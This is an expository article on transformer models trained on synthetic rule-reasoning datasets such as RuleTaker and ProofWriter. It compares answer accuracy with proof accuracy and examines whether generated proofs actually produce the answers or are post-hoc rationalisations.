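# When the answer and the proof disagree: transformers trained on synthetic rule reasoning

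## The task, the proofs and how the two can disagree

Rule reasoning in natural language is a test for language models in which the text contains everything needed to answer the question. A model reads a few facts ("Charlie is blue") and if-then rules ("Kind people are young") in simple English and decides whether another statement follows from them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the task in its present form in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, along with datasets and models called RuleTaker. Their models were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and they output only true or false.

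Later models also output a proof. Usually the answer and the proof are both right. Sometimes, and quite often when the proof is long, a right answer comes with a wrong or missing proof. Occasionally a correct proof comes with an answer that contradicts it. A computer program generates most of the theories and questions, so researchers know the correct answers and proofs and can count these mismatches exactly. It is harder to tell from the mismatches whether a model uses the proof to work out its answer, or gets the answer some other way and writes a proof to go with it.

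### A worked example

A *theory* is the set of facts and rules. The *question* is a statement whose truth the model has to decide from the theory alone, the *label* is the correct verdict on it, and the *proof* is a derivation that supports the verdict. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, illustrate the task with eight sentences:

| Facts | Rules |
|---|---|
| Charlie is blue (fact16) | If someone is blue then they are kind (rule11) |
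| Charlie is big (fact5) | Kind people are young (rule12) |
| Erin is young (fact1) | If someone is big and young then they are quiet (rule18) |
| Dave is white (fact6) | If someone is young and not kind then they are big (rule10) |

The question is "Charlie is quiet." Charlie is blue, so by rule11 he is kind. Kind people are young, so he is young. He is also big, and by rule18 anyone both big and young is quiet, so the label is true. The proof doesn't involve Erin, Dave or rule10, and a model has to learn to ignore such distractors.

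*Proof depth* is the number of successive rule applications a proof needs, which is three here. At depth 0, the question repeats a stated fact, and the proof is that fact.

Formally, a proof is a directed graph without loops. Arrows run from a fact to the rule whose condition it helps to satisfy, and from a rule to the new fact that follows:

```
Charlie is blue (fact16)
  --> rule11 --> Charlie is kind (conc3)
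  --> rule12 --> Charlie is young (conc2) --+

+--> rule18 --> Charlie is quiet (conc1)
                 Charlie is big (fact5) ----+
```

A language model outputs text, so the graph has to become a string. The ProofWriter model (the paper's name is also that of its model and datasets) writes it like this:

```
# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16
```

The "%" sign ties a rule to its conclusion, "#" introduces a conclusion followed by whatever supports it, and "&" comes before two conditions that must both hold. The string therefore runs backwards from the answer. It begins with conc1, which rests on rule18, fact5 and conc2; conc2 rests on rule12 and conc3; conc3 rests on rule11 and fact16. Since labels such as conc1 do not occur in the theory, the model appends a key that spells them out:

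```
with conc1: Charlie is quiet.; conc2: Charlie is young.; conc3: Charlie is kind.
```

For the opposite question, "Charlie is not quiet", the label is false, but the reference proof stays the same. It proves that Charlie is quiet, and the model has to infer from this that the answer is false.

### Negation and missing proofs

The eight sentences don't imply that Dave is quiet or that he isn't. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement without a proof counts as false, so "Dave is quiet" is false and "Dave is not quiet" is true. Under the *open-world assumption*, both statements are unknown. Open-world theories may also contain negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, which would be redundant in a closed world.

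The closed world uses *negation as failure*, which means that "not X" counts as established when no proof of X exists. Suppose the eight sentences are the whole theory. Erin is young. She would be kind only if she were blue, and nothing makes her blue, so "Erin is not kind" holds by default. It then follows from rule10 that she is big, and from rule18 that she is quiet. This proof relies on "Erin is not kind", which appears nowhere in the theory, so a reader can check it only by searching the whole theory and finding no proof that she is kind. In an open world, "Erin is quiet" would be unknown. The convention can also clash with common sense. As Clark and colleagues point out, a model given only the rule that a car without gas does not work will conclude that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

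When a statement has no proof, the original RuleTaker annotation supplies a failed attempt in its place. *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first model to output proofs on this data, describes this attempt as the shallowest branch of the search that fails. Strings of this kind survive in *proofwriter processed OWA*, a copy of the open-world records on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. For the statement "Harry is blue", one record gives "(rule7 <- rule2 <- FAIL)". Rule7 would make Harry blue if he were kind and big, and rule2 would make him kind if he were young and nice. The attempt fails at rule2 because nothing makes him young.

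ProofWriter replaces all this with the single word "None". This affects the scores, because a model trained on the older annotation has to reproduce one particular dead end to get credit, whereas a ProofWriter model that correctly finds no proof only has to output that word. The test set for ProofWriter's deepest dataset contains about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and about 8,000 with no proof, so "None" is the correct output for roughly two questions in five.

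### The datasets and the first result

To build RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues wrote a program that generates a small random theory in formal logic, with at most 16 facts and 9 rules, and derives everything that follows from it. The program picks questions from both derivable and underivable statements, negates some of each to balance true and false labels, and turns everything into English with templates. Half of the examples are about people and their attributes, and the rest are about animals that also chase, eat or like one another. The five datasets have 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and no theory appears in both the training and test data.

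Two more datasets test how well the skill transfers. Birds-Electricity, used only for testing, has 5,270 questions about hand-written theories. One theory is a classic logic puzzle about which birds can fly, and the others describe simple electrical circuits. ParaRules has 40,000 questions about roughly 2,000 theories that crowdworkers reworded. For example, "Bob is cold" might become a sentence about Bob sitting in the snow and crying.

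Tafjord and colleagues later regenerated the five main datasets under each of the two assumptions, partly to fix flaws in how negation was handled. A bug had let through a few theories with more than one valid assignment of truth values. The new datasets list every possible proof of each provable question, including the intermediate conclusions. Some questions in the deepest dataset have more than 3,000 proofs.

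Later work builds on the 2020 RuleTaker result. Clark and colleagues took RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to classify each question as true or false. It got 99% of test questions right, where guessing would get 50%. A version trained only on questions up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5. Neither the training nor the output included proofs, so the model does not need to write a proof to reach these answers.

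Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was "reasoning", and claimed only that it reproduces the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner. For true statements in theories without negation, they deleted the theory's sentences one at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the answer correctly stayed true more than 99% of the time. When the sentence was essential to every proof, the answer correctly flipped to false 81% of the time, but in the other 19% of cases the model still called the statement true. The model was therefore quite sensitive to the right sentences, but a theorem prover would have scored 100%, so something besides correct deduction must explain the errors. On the largest set of circuit questions, the model with the deepest training scored only 76.7%, compared with 97.5% for a model trained to depth 1.

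### Scoring answers and proofs

Four measures recur in this literature.

- *Answer accuracy* is the share of questions to which the model gives the right label.
- *Proof accuracy* is the share for which the generated proof exactly matches a reference proof. If a question has several reference proofs, matching any one of them is enough.
- *Full accuracy* is the share with both a right answer and a matching proof.
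- *Proof validity* concerns the argument itself: whether every step follows from the theory or from earlier steps, regardless of any reference.

Answer accuracy (A), proof accuracy (P) and full accuracy (F) together determine how often the answer and proof disagree. A − F is the share of questions with a right answer but no matching proof, and P − F is the share with a matching proof but a wrong answer. A − P is less informative because it subtracts one kind of mismatch from the other. Suppose A is 95% and P is 90%. If F is also 90%, then 5% of questions have a right answer without a matching proof and none have the reverse. If F is 87%, the figures are 8% and 3%, but A − P is still five points.

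Tafjord and colleagues say that their "proof correctness" is the same strict score that Saha and colleagues call "full accuracy". When comparing their model with Saha's model, PRover, Tafjord and colleagues also ignored intermediate conclusions, which PRover does not generate. A proof could then match on its facts and rules even if an intermediate conclusion was wrong.

A valid proof can also score zero if it takes a needless but legitimate detour that no reference takes. Under the older annotation, a failed branch can match its reference perfectly without proving anything. Some researchers therefore inspect the steps themselves. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, scored the logical consistency of proofs separately from the final answers, on a related task about family relationships. *Reasoning in Transformers*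 (2024) counts a proof as consistent only if it has no faulty or missing steps. It classifies failures as using rules that are not in the theory, applying rules whose conditions the facts do not satisfy, declaring the question proved prematurely, or stopping the search too soon.

### Four combinations

| | Correct proof | Wrong or missing proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Both succeed | Inconsistent: the answer lacks its support |
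| **Wrong answer** | Inconsistent: the answer contradicts its support | Both fail |

Charlie's theory illustrates both inconsistent cases, here with invented outputs. Asked whether Charlie is quiet, a model answers "true" and offers as proof that Charlie is big and Erin is young, so Charlie is quiet by rule18. The answer is right, but the proof is invalid because rule18 requires the same person to be both big and young. A model that answers "true" and writes "None" as its proof also gives the right answer without a valid proof, but the failure is easier to see.

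In the reverse case, the question is whether Charlie is *not* quiet. The model correctly derives that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet, but answers "true". Its proof matches the reference proof exactly and shows that the answer should have been "false".

Real outputs contain errors much like the first of these. *LAMBADA* (2022) examines by hand 50 ProofWriter questions that a large language model labelled correctly, to find out why the written steps were so often wrong. The main causes were invented facts or rules, trouble with rules that have two conditions, and steps that did not follow. One output used the rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel, which was neither in the theory nor derivable from it.

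Clear examples of a correct proof with a wrong answer are rarer, but two papers report similar errors. *FaiRR* (2022), which presents a later rule-reasoning model, reports a manual check of 50 errors from that model and 50 from the version of ProofWriter that derives one fact at a time. In 20% of the FaiRR errors and 30% of the ProofWriter errors, the conclusion did not follow from the facts and rule the model had cited for it. According to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), model-written reasoning on ProofWriter questions still ends in "disproved" for a provable statement, or the other way round, often enough that the researchers added a second proof attempt to catch it.

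### What produces the answer?

Suppose a model gets both the answer and the proof right. Three quite different processes could lie behind that, and they differ in how the model would respond if someone altered part of its output while leaving the theory and question alone:

| Structure | Someone alters the written proof | Someone alters the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| The proof produces the answer | The answer changes | The proof stays as it was |
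| The answer produces the proof | The answer stays as it was | The proof changes |
| One hidden computation produces both | The answer stays as it was | The proof stays as it was |

The answer is *causally dependent* on the proof if changing the proof would change the answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, give this a measurable form for the step-by-step reasoning that large language models write before they answer. In the terms used here, with C for the theory and Q for the question, they estimate

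E(answer | C, Q, do(proof)) − E(answer | C, Q),

where "do(proof)" means that the experimenter sets the proof by hand instead of letting the model write it. If the average shift is reliably different from zero, the proof has an effect on the answer.

Bao and colleagues call the structure in the table's top row a causal chain, or "reasoning", and the one in the bottom row a common cause, or "explaining". A model that explains has some internal leaning towards an answer and writes steps to suit it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) likewise treats text written under a common cause as a post-hoc account of a belief the model already holds. The two structures can also mix, and a mixture was the most common finding in Bao and colleagues' experiments.

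The middle row of the table matters most where the answer comes first in the text. ProofWriter's one-pass model writes its answer before its proof, and some of the proofs that Gontier and colleagues used for training state the answer before the steps that explain it. In either of the lower two rows, the model writes a *post-hoc proof*, which is a proof for an answer it reached without using that proof.

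High scores cannot show which of the three structures is right, because a competent model would produce right answers and right proofs under all of them. Mismatches are better evidence, though weaker than they first appear. A right answer with a broken proof does not show that the answer came from somewhere else, because a broken proof can still end in the right conclusion. The bad proof about Erin's youth ends in "Charlie is quiet", so a model that read its answer off that last line would correctly say "true". A correct proof with a contradictory answer is stronger evidence that the answer does not depend on the proof, although the model may only have mishandled the word "not" at the final step. Testing whether the answer depends on the proof requires changing the proof and checking whether the answer changes.

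### Justification and explanation

How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Suppose the theory is a shop's refund policy and the question is whether a certain customer qualifies. An employee can check each step of the proof against the policy, and if every step holds, the customer qualifies. A valid proof justifies its conclusion whether the model derived the answer from the proof, wrote the proof afterwards or guessed. This protection depends on how carefully the employee checks, and it largely disappears when the output is "None", because there are no steps to check.

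Suppose the employee also wants to know how the model reaches its answers, perhaps so as to trust it on cases that nobody will check. A valid proof helps with that only if the answer depends on it. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever the policy has many rules, and then finds a proof whenever one exists. Its proofs could all be valid in the cases where "true" is correct, but the employee could not learn from them how the model handles a long policy under which the customer does not qualify. Tafjord and colleagues make this distinction by calling a proof "faithful" if it consists of inference steps the model actually took, rather than a rationalisation after the fact. Testing whether the answer depends on the proof requires access to the model, whereas anyone with the theory and the proof can check validity.

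## Comparing answer scores with proof scores

The simplest way to look for mismatches is to compare how often a model's answers are correct with how often its proofs are. On questions that need five successive rule applications, PRover gives the right answer 99.3% of the time but a proof that matches a reference only 65.1% of the time. So on about a third of these questions, its answer is right but its proof matches no reference.

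### The gap at each depth

PRover does not write its proof as text. One component picks the facts and rules that belong in the proof, a second decides which of them to link, and a third outputs true or false. ProofWriter writes everything as text, and its *all-at-once* version produces the answer and the whole proof in a single pass. Tafjord and colleagues compared this version with PRover on the same 20,192 test questions, after training on the dataset that goes up to depth 5:

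| Depth | Questions | PRover answers | PRover proofs | Gap | ProofWriter answers | ProofWriter proofs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 100 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 5.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 14.0 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 18.6 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 98.8 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 7.7 |
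| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 34.2 | 99.3 | 86.4 | 12.9 |
| All | 20,192 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 12.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 3.0 |

The "proofs" columns give full accuracy, which counts a question only if it has both a correct answer and a matching proof. The gap between the answer and proof scores is therefore exactly the share of questions with a correct answer but no matching proof. At depth 5, that is about 685 questions for PRover and 258 for ProofWriter.

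Answer accuracy barely changes with depth in either model, while proof accuracy falls steadily, so a right answer doesn't require a perfect proof. These scores leave open whether the answer depends on the proof but is unaffected by small errors in it, or doesn't depend on the proof at all.

ProofWriter's gap is smaller partly because its proofs are better and partly because its targets are easier, since it can write "None" where PRover has to reproduce a failed search. The easier targets affect the depth-5 row least because, as Clark and colleagues point out, most questions at the greater depths are provable. The difference in that row, 86.4% for ProofWriter against 65.1% for PRover, mainly reflects how well each model produces actual proofs.

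### Questions deeper than the training data

The gap widens sharply when the test questions need longer proofs than any in training. Tafjord and colleagues trained the all-at-once model on questions up to depth 3 and tested it up to depth 5, using the regenerated closed-world and open-world datasets:

| Test depth | Closed-world answers | Closed-world proofs | Open-world answers | Open-world proofs |
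|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.8 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.3 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 93.7 | 35.1 |

When the training data includes depth-5 questions, the same type of model matches a reference proof about 90% of the time at that depth, so the length of the proofs alone doesn't explain the collapse in proof scores. ProofWriter's iterative version, which derives one fact at a time, still gets 87.8% of closed-world proofs right at depth 5 after training on theories up to depth 3. Where proof scores collapse, answer scores barely drop in the open world and drop more in the closed world, though still much less than proof scores do.

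The main results come from a model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When Tafjord and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 770 million parameters, it gave more correct answers but fewer correct proofs. At depth 5 in the closed world, the smaller model got 92.3% of answers and 12.4% of proofs right, compared with 72.9% and 27.4% for the larger model. In the open world, the smaller model got 98.9% of answers and 24.4% of proofs right, compared with 93.7% and 35.1% for the larger one.

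Something similar happened with PRobr, a model that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* to improve on PRover. On the largest set of circuit questions, PRobr got 95.6% of answers right, compared with PRover's 84.8%, but its proof accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.7% compared with 80.6%. PRobr takes its predicted proof into account when it answers, so linking the answer to the proof does not guarantee that both scores improve together.

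Each comparison is between two trained models that differ in more than one skill. Still, the results suggest that answer accuracy is an unreliable proxy for proof quality, and the reverse.

### How quickly each skill is learned

PRover's answers also improve much earlier in training than its proofs. Saha and colleagues trained it on 10,000, 30,000 and about 70,000 questions and tested each version on the same data:

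| Training questions | Answer accuracy | Proof accuracy | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| 30,000 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 70,000 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Increasing PRover's training set from 30,000 to 70,000 questions raises answer accuracy by 1.5 points and full accuracy by nearly 15. Most of the proofs it learns to write from the added data are therefore for kinds of questions it could already answer.

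The model may learn to answer first and to justify its answers later, but the difference in scores could also arise because a proof requires more correct decisions. An answer is a choice between two labels, while a proof requires a correct decision about each of up to 25 facts and rules, and then about the links between the chosen ones. A single mistake reduces the proof score to zero. A model that built every answer from its proof would therefore show a similar curve if its early proofs were mostly right and contained small errors that did not affect the conclusion.

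### How often a wrong proof comes with a right answer

The gap between answer accuracy A and proof accuracy P depends on how many proofs are wrong. A more informative number is the probability that the answer is right *given* that the proof is wrong. Published tables rarely include it, but A and P are enough to calculate a minimum.

Questions with both a right answer and a right proof can make up at most P of the total, since P counts all the right proofs. The remaining right answers, at least A − P of the total, must come with wrong proofs. Wrong proofs make up 1 − P of the total. Dividing one by the other gives

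Pr(answer right | proof wrong) ≥ (A − P) / (1 − P).

The right-hand side also equals 1 − (1 − A)/(1 − P), which is easier to interpret. In the worst case, where every wrong answer comes with a wrong proof, the fraction (1 − A)/(1 − P) is the share of wrong proofs that come with wrong answers.

At depth 5, PRover's answer accuracy is 0.993 and its proof accuracy is 0.651, so at least 98% of its wrong proofs (0.342/0.349) came with a correct answer. About 699 proofs were wrong, and at most 14 of those can have come with a wrong answer.

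Tafjord and colleagues report full accuracy F instead of P, but the bound still holds with F in its place. The exact probability is (A − F)/(1 − P), and because F cannot exceed P, replacing P with F in the denominator cannot increase the fraction. For all-at-once ProofWriter at depth 5 after training to depth 3, the bound is 0.586/0.649, or 90%, in the open world and 0.455/0.726, or 63%, in the closed world.

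Random guessing is the baseline for these percentages. It gets 50% with two labels and 33% with the three labels of the open world, although a model that recognised a statement as provable would be guessing between two labels and would again get 50%. A model can also do much worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained only on depth-0 questions learned to call every fact false unless the theory stated it, and it scored 11.2% at depth 5.

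If, on questions with a wrong proof, a model works out some answers correctly and guesses the rest by coin flip, PRover would have to work out 96% of the answers to reach its 98% score. To reach its own scores, ProofWriter would have to work out about 81% in the open world but only about 25% in the closed world. Luck therefore cannot explain the first two scores, but guessing might account for much of the closed-world result. A coin flip is a fair estimate of how well a model can do without deduction only if the data contain no shortcuts, meaning statistical cues that predict the answer.

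The same calculation gives very different results on other test sets:

| Model and test | Answers | Proofs | Right answer given wrong proof, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, depth 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 98% |
| ProofWriter, depth 5, same data | 99.3 | 86.4 | 95% |
| ProofWriter, trained to depth 3, depth 5, open world | 93.7 | 35.1 | 90% |
| ProofWriter, trained to depth 3, depth 5, closed world | 72.9 | 27.4 | 63% |
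| PRover, reworded theories, depth 4 | 88.0 | 76.1 | 50% |
| PRover, largest set of circuit questions | 84.8 | 80.6 | 22% |

The reworded theories come from ParaRules. The depth 4 row is a rough estimate because it covers only 142 questions. The last row covers 4,224 questions, and PRover's proof accuracy and full accuracy there are equal to one decimal place, so 22% is close to the true value and not just a minimum. When PRover gets the proof wrong on these circuit questions, it usually gets the answer wrong too, more often than random guessing would.

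The kind of mistake involved probably explains this. When Clark and colleagues examined their own answer-only model's failures on these questions, they found that almost all involved a statement that some rule would establish if its conditions held, when in fact they did not. "The radio is playing" is such a statement if the circuit has no radio. A model that overlooks the missing condition will answer "true" and also give a proof that the radio is playing, so both outputs are wrong for the same reason. In a long chain of templated rules, by contrast, a model can get one step wrong and still reach the right answer.

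Some errors in how PRover processes the theory damage both its answers and its proofs. That would happen if the answer came from the proof, but it would also happen if both came from one hidden computation that contained the error.

### Correct proofs with wrong answers

P − F measures the opposite mismatch, a correct proof with a wrong answer. For PRover with its full training data, it ranges from 0 to 0.7 points on the larger test sets. On the main dataset, it is zero at most depths and never exceeds 0.1 points.

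Saha and colleagues take this near-equality as empirical confirmation that the answers and proofs are consistent. It does show that a correct proof almost always comes with a right answer, but it doesn't show what happens when the proof is wrong. The depth-5 figures show that the answer is nearly always right even then. A consistent reasoner with a wrong proof might be expected to get the answer wrong at least some of the time, but PRover does so in at most 14 of about 699 such cases.

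Even the first half of the claim is weaker than it looks. A question adds to the difference between proof accuracy and full accuracy only if its answer is wrong, so the difference can't exceed 1 − A. With 99.3% of answers right, that limit is 0.7 points, however answers and proofs are related. If the two succeeded or failed independently, full accuracy on the main test set would be 0.993 × 0.871, or 86.5%. The observed 87.1% is evidence of some connection, but the two scores are nearly equal mostly because answer accuracy is high.

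On the reworded theories, proof accuracy and full accuracy differ most at depth 1, where they are 98.0% and 97.3%. The gap is small, but only 1.4% of the answers at that depth are wrong, so about half of the wrong answers came with a correct proof.

The circuit questions support Saha and colleagues' argument better, because PRover gets enough of these answers wrong for a mismatch to show up. If answer and proof correctness were independent, full accuracy on the largest set would be about 68%, but it is 80.6%. Part of the gap may arise because some questions are easier than others, and a model tends to get both parts of an easy question right.

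The opposite mismatch, a correct proof with a wrong answer, becomes more common with less training. It reaches 1.3 points when PRover is trained on 10,000 questions, and 1.9 points when it is trained on questions no deeper than 1 and tested on the full range of depths. Sun and colleagues retrained PRover on 1,000 questions and got 51.3% answer accuracy, 28.0% proof accuracy and 15.0% full accuracy. Nearly half of the correct proofs came with the wrong answer. Full accuracy would be 14.4% if the answer and the proof were independent, so the two are almost unrelated at this stage of learning.

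Sun and colleagues attribute this to PRover's design, in which the answer and proof components share an underlying network but can make independent errors, especially when data are scarce. The result also shows that more training can make PRover's outputs agree without changing how the components are connected. Agreement in the fully trained model is therefore poor evidence that its answer component has come to rely on the proof.

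### What exact matching gets wrong

In all these figures, a proof counts as wrong if it doesn't match a reference proof. Some of the proofs counted as wrong might be acceptable, which would make the gap between answer and proof scores smaller than it appears.

One concern is that a question can have several valid proofs. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) trained models in *MULTIPROVER* to generate a set of proofs for each question, and counted the reference proofs. About 87% of questions in the deepest dataset have a single reference proof. The share with more than one rises from 7% at depth 0 to 23% at depth 5, and one training question has 1,350 proofs.

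The rule-reasoning data list all the proofs of each provable question, so any valid proof usually scores as correct. Valid proofs are more likely to be marked wrong in datasets whose annotators wrote the proofs by hand. *EntailmentBank*, for example, contains 1,840 expert-written proof trees, and *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) warns that the dataset's official metrics do not account for other valid trees.

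Having several proofs may still make a question harder. Saha, Yadav and Bansal also scored PRover by a stricter rule that requires all the proofs of a question, and its score fell from 87.1% to 81.2%. Since PRover outputs only one proof, it can pass the stricter test only on questions that have just one. The two scores imply that it succeeds on about 93% of single-proof questions but only about 45% of the others, even though those have more proofs it could match. Greater depth probably explains part of the gap. Training may also contribute, because PRover is given only one of the valid proofs for each question, with nothing to indicate that the others are equally good.

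Models that generate sets of proofs still score higher on answers than on proofs. The better of the two multiPRover models answers 99.5% of questions correctly and produces both the right answer and the complete set of proofs for 85.5%. Its learning curve also resembles PRover's, with scores of 86.1% and 39.5% after 10,000 training questions.

Near misses are another reason for caution. Saha and colleagues report that PRover gets on average 6 of the 7 links in a depth-5 proof right, which makes a proof accuracy of 65.1% sound harsh. But the average includes the perfect proofs. If 65.1% of proofs have all seven links right and the overall average is six, the imperfect ones average

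(6 − 0.651 × 7) / 0.349 ≈ 4.1

correct links out of seven. This is only a rough figure, because proofs vary in length and Saha and colleagues give the average in whole numbers. It does suggest that many of the failures involve more than a single slip.

The errors also differ in how much they matter. When PRover chooses the wrong facts and rules for a depth-5 proof, it only leaves something out 42% of the time, only adds something 25% of the time, and does both in the remaining third. An omission leaves the proof incomplete. For example, the proof that Charlie is quiet needs "Charlie is big" because the last rule requires someone both big and young. Additions might be harmless if the extra material is true but unnecessary.

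About 35% of PRover's incorrect sets of links contain every link in the reference plus some extra ones. If all of these counted as valid proofs, depth-5 proof accuracy would rise from 65% to about 77%, and the probability of a right answer given a wrong proof would still be at least 97%. That minimum would drop to 50% only if just 1.4% of all the proofs were wrong. Exact matching would then have to be wrongly rejecting about 96% of the proofs it rejects, which is hard to believe given how many of them omit links in the reference.

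Researchers have also tried to score proofs with less reliance on a reference proof. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) questions whether strict proof accuracy measures reasoning ability, and also reports more relaxed scores. One accepts steps that combine several deductions, and another accepts steps that need rules of logic beyond those in the reference proof. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) scores the soundness of individual steps separately from the final answer, and checks whether each step makes a single inference.

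Answers and proofs can disagree even when the proof isn't compared with a reference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which uses automated theorem provers to check written reasoning, gives an example from the ProofWriter data. Two older chatbot models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, reached the right conclusion. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning would be invalid whichever reference proof was chosen, because two steps included unsupported information, another contradicted the theory, and the chain as a whole failed to establish the conclusion.

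### Questions whose proof is "None"

The roughly 8,000 ProofWriter test questions whose correct proof is just "None" make the overall gap between answer and proof scores look smaller. On these questions, the all-at-once model trained to depth 3 scores 99.6% for both answers and proofs in the closed world, and 99.4% for both in the open world. This is expected, because once a model predicts "None", the closed-world answer depends only on whether the question contains "not", and the open-world answer is always "unknown". A gap of zero on these questions is therefore much weaker evidence of good reasoning than a gap of zero on questions that need a derivation.

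The overall closed-world proof score for this model is 88.9%. To see what it would be without the unprovable questions, we can average the scores for depths 0 to 5, which have about 2,000 questions each:

(100 + 99.7 + 98.2 + 93.4 + 69.9 + 27.4) / 6 = 81.4%.

The corresponding answer score falls only from 96.6% to 94.5%, so the gap grows from under 8 points to about 13. Depth-0 questions are also easy, since their proof is a single stated fact. Leaving them out as well lowers the proof score to 77.7% and the answer score to 93.4%, a gap of nearly 16 points. An overall proof score can depend as much on the mix of questions as on the model, so a fair comparison needs the scores at each depth.

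### Two models with the same scores

Even perfect scoring would leave the main question open. Consider two invented models, each tested on 100 provable questions at depth 5.

Model R writes a proof, then reads its answer off the last line. Its proofs often have a fault in the middle. In a proof about Charlie, for example, it might omit that he is big, but the last line still reads "Charlie is quiet", so the answer is right. In one case the last line is wrong, so the answer is wrong too.

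Model S computes its answer internally, without using the proof. A separate component writes the proof and often makes mistakes because the proofs are long. The answer is wrong on one especially confusing question, and the proof happens to be wrong there too.

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, matching proof | 65 | 65 |
| Right answer, faulty proof | 34 | 34 |
| Wrong answer, matching proof | 0 | 0 |
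| Wrong answer, faulty proof | 1 | 1 |
| Answers that change if someone reverses the proof's last line | 100 | 0 |

Models R and S both have 99% answer accuracy, 65% proof accuracy and 65% full accuracy, close to PRover's real scores at depth 5. In both, the answer is right in 34 of the 35 cases where the proof is wrong. Every statistic discussed so far is the same for both models. Only the last row differs between them, and filling it in requires an experiment on the model.

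Reading the faulty proofs would help a little in telling Model R from Model S. Model R's answer must always agree with the last line of its proof, so a single right answer after a proof that ends in the opposite conclusion would rule out Model R. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because Model S could also write proofs that end in the right conclusion. Readers can't do this check directly on PRover's proofs, since they list facts, rules and links without stating any conclusions.

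## Model designs and whether the answer can depend on the proof

For some models, the design is enough to tell Model R from Model S without an experiment. If a model fixes its answer before it starts generating the proof, or computes the two in separate components, changing the proof cannot change the answer. Other designs require the answer to depend on at least part of the proof, and some allow this dependence without requiring it.

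### Separate components for the answer and the proof

PRover has a single encoder, a RoBERTa model that turns the theory and question into lists of numbers called embeddings. There is one embedding for every word and one that summarises the whole input. Three small classifiers work from these:

- The *answer classifier* takes the summary embedding and outputs probabilities for true and false.
- The *node classifier* averages the word embeddings within each fact or rule and decides whether that sentence belongs in the proof. An extra node stands for negation as failure.
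- The *edge classifier* takes two sentences at a time, combines their embeddings with the difference between them, and decides whether an arrow runs from one to the other.

Training minimises the sum of the three classifiers' errors, L = L(answer) + L(node) + L(edge). At test time, an integer program (a method for making many yes-or-no choices under constraints) assembles the proof. It keeps the nodes already chosen and selects the set of arrows that best fits the edge probabilities, subject to rules such as "no arrow between two facts" and "the graph must be in one piece".

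None of this feeds back into the answer classifier, so swapping the whole proof for a different one would not change the answer. The scores are consistent with this. When Saha and colleagues removed the constraints from training and left out the integer program, proof accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.9%, while answer accuracy went from 99.3% to 99.4%. RuleTaker, which has the same answer classifier but no proof components, scores 99.2%.

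Learning to write proofs can still affect the answers, because all three errors adjust the same encoder. After training on depth-0 questions only, PRover beat RuleTaker by about 15 points in answer accuracy on the full test set, and Saha and colleagues partly credit the proofs in its training data. But the proof PRover outputs for a question has no effect on its answer to that question.

PRover therefore produces the answer and the proof from one hidden computation. For example, it computes the embedding of the negation-as-failure node directly from the summary embedding that the answer classifier uses. We can't tell from the design whether the encoder carries out a deduction or relies on something cruder.

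Saha and colleagues mention the alternative of making the answer component take the predicted nodes and edges as input. PRobr, by Sun and colleagues, partly links the two by defining a joint probability distribution over answers and proofs, so that a change in one can make the other more or less likely. But a joint distribution has no direction, so the answer can also influence the proof.

A model can also build its proof step by step without its answer depending on the proof. *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents IBR, a model that starts from the question and adds one fact or rule at a time until the proof is complete. Before it adds anything, it predicts the answer from the summary embedding, as PRover does. A separate classifier predicts whether the proof will succeed or fail, and that prediction guides the construction.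 The two predictions can contradict each other. If the proof of a positive statement fails, the answer should be false, but nothing in IBR prevents it from predicting both a failed proof and the answer "true".

### Writing the answer before the proof

All-at-once ProofWriter has no separate components. It is a T5 model, a transformer that takes in text and writes text, and its output has the form "answer = True; proof = ...". With A for the answer, P for the proof, C for the theory and Q for the question, the probability of a complete output is

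p(A, P | C, Q) = p(A | C, Q) × p(P | A, C, Q).

The chain rule of probability allows this factorisation for any model, and also the reverse, p(P | C, Q) × p(A | P, C, Q). ProofWriter generates the answer before the proof, so P is not among the inputs when it generates the answer. Bao and colleagues' measure of the proof's effect on the answer is therefore exactly zero by construction. But editing the answer can change the proof, because the answer is an input when the model generates the proof.

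Some programs generate several complete outputs and keep the most probable one. Such a program could select an answer because the proof that follows it is very probable, but editing the finished proof would still not change the answer.

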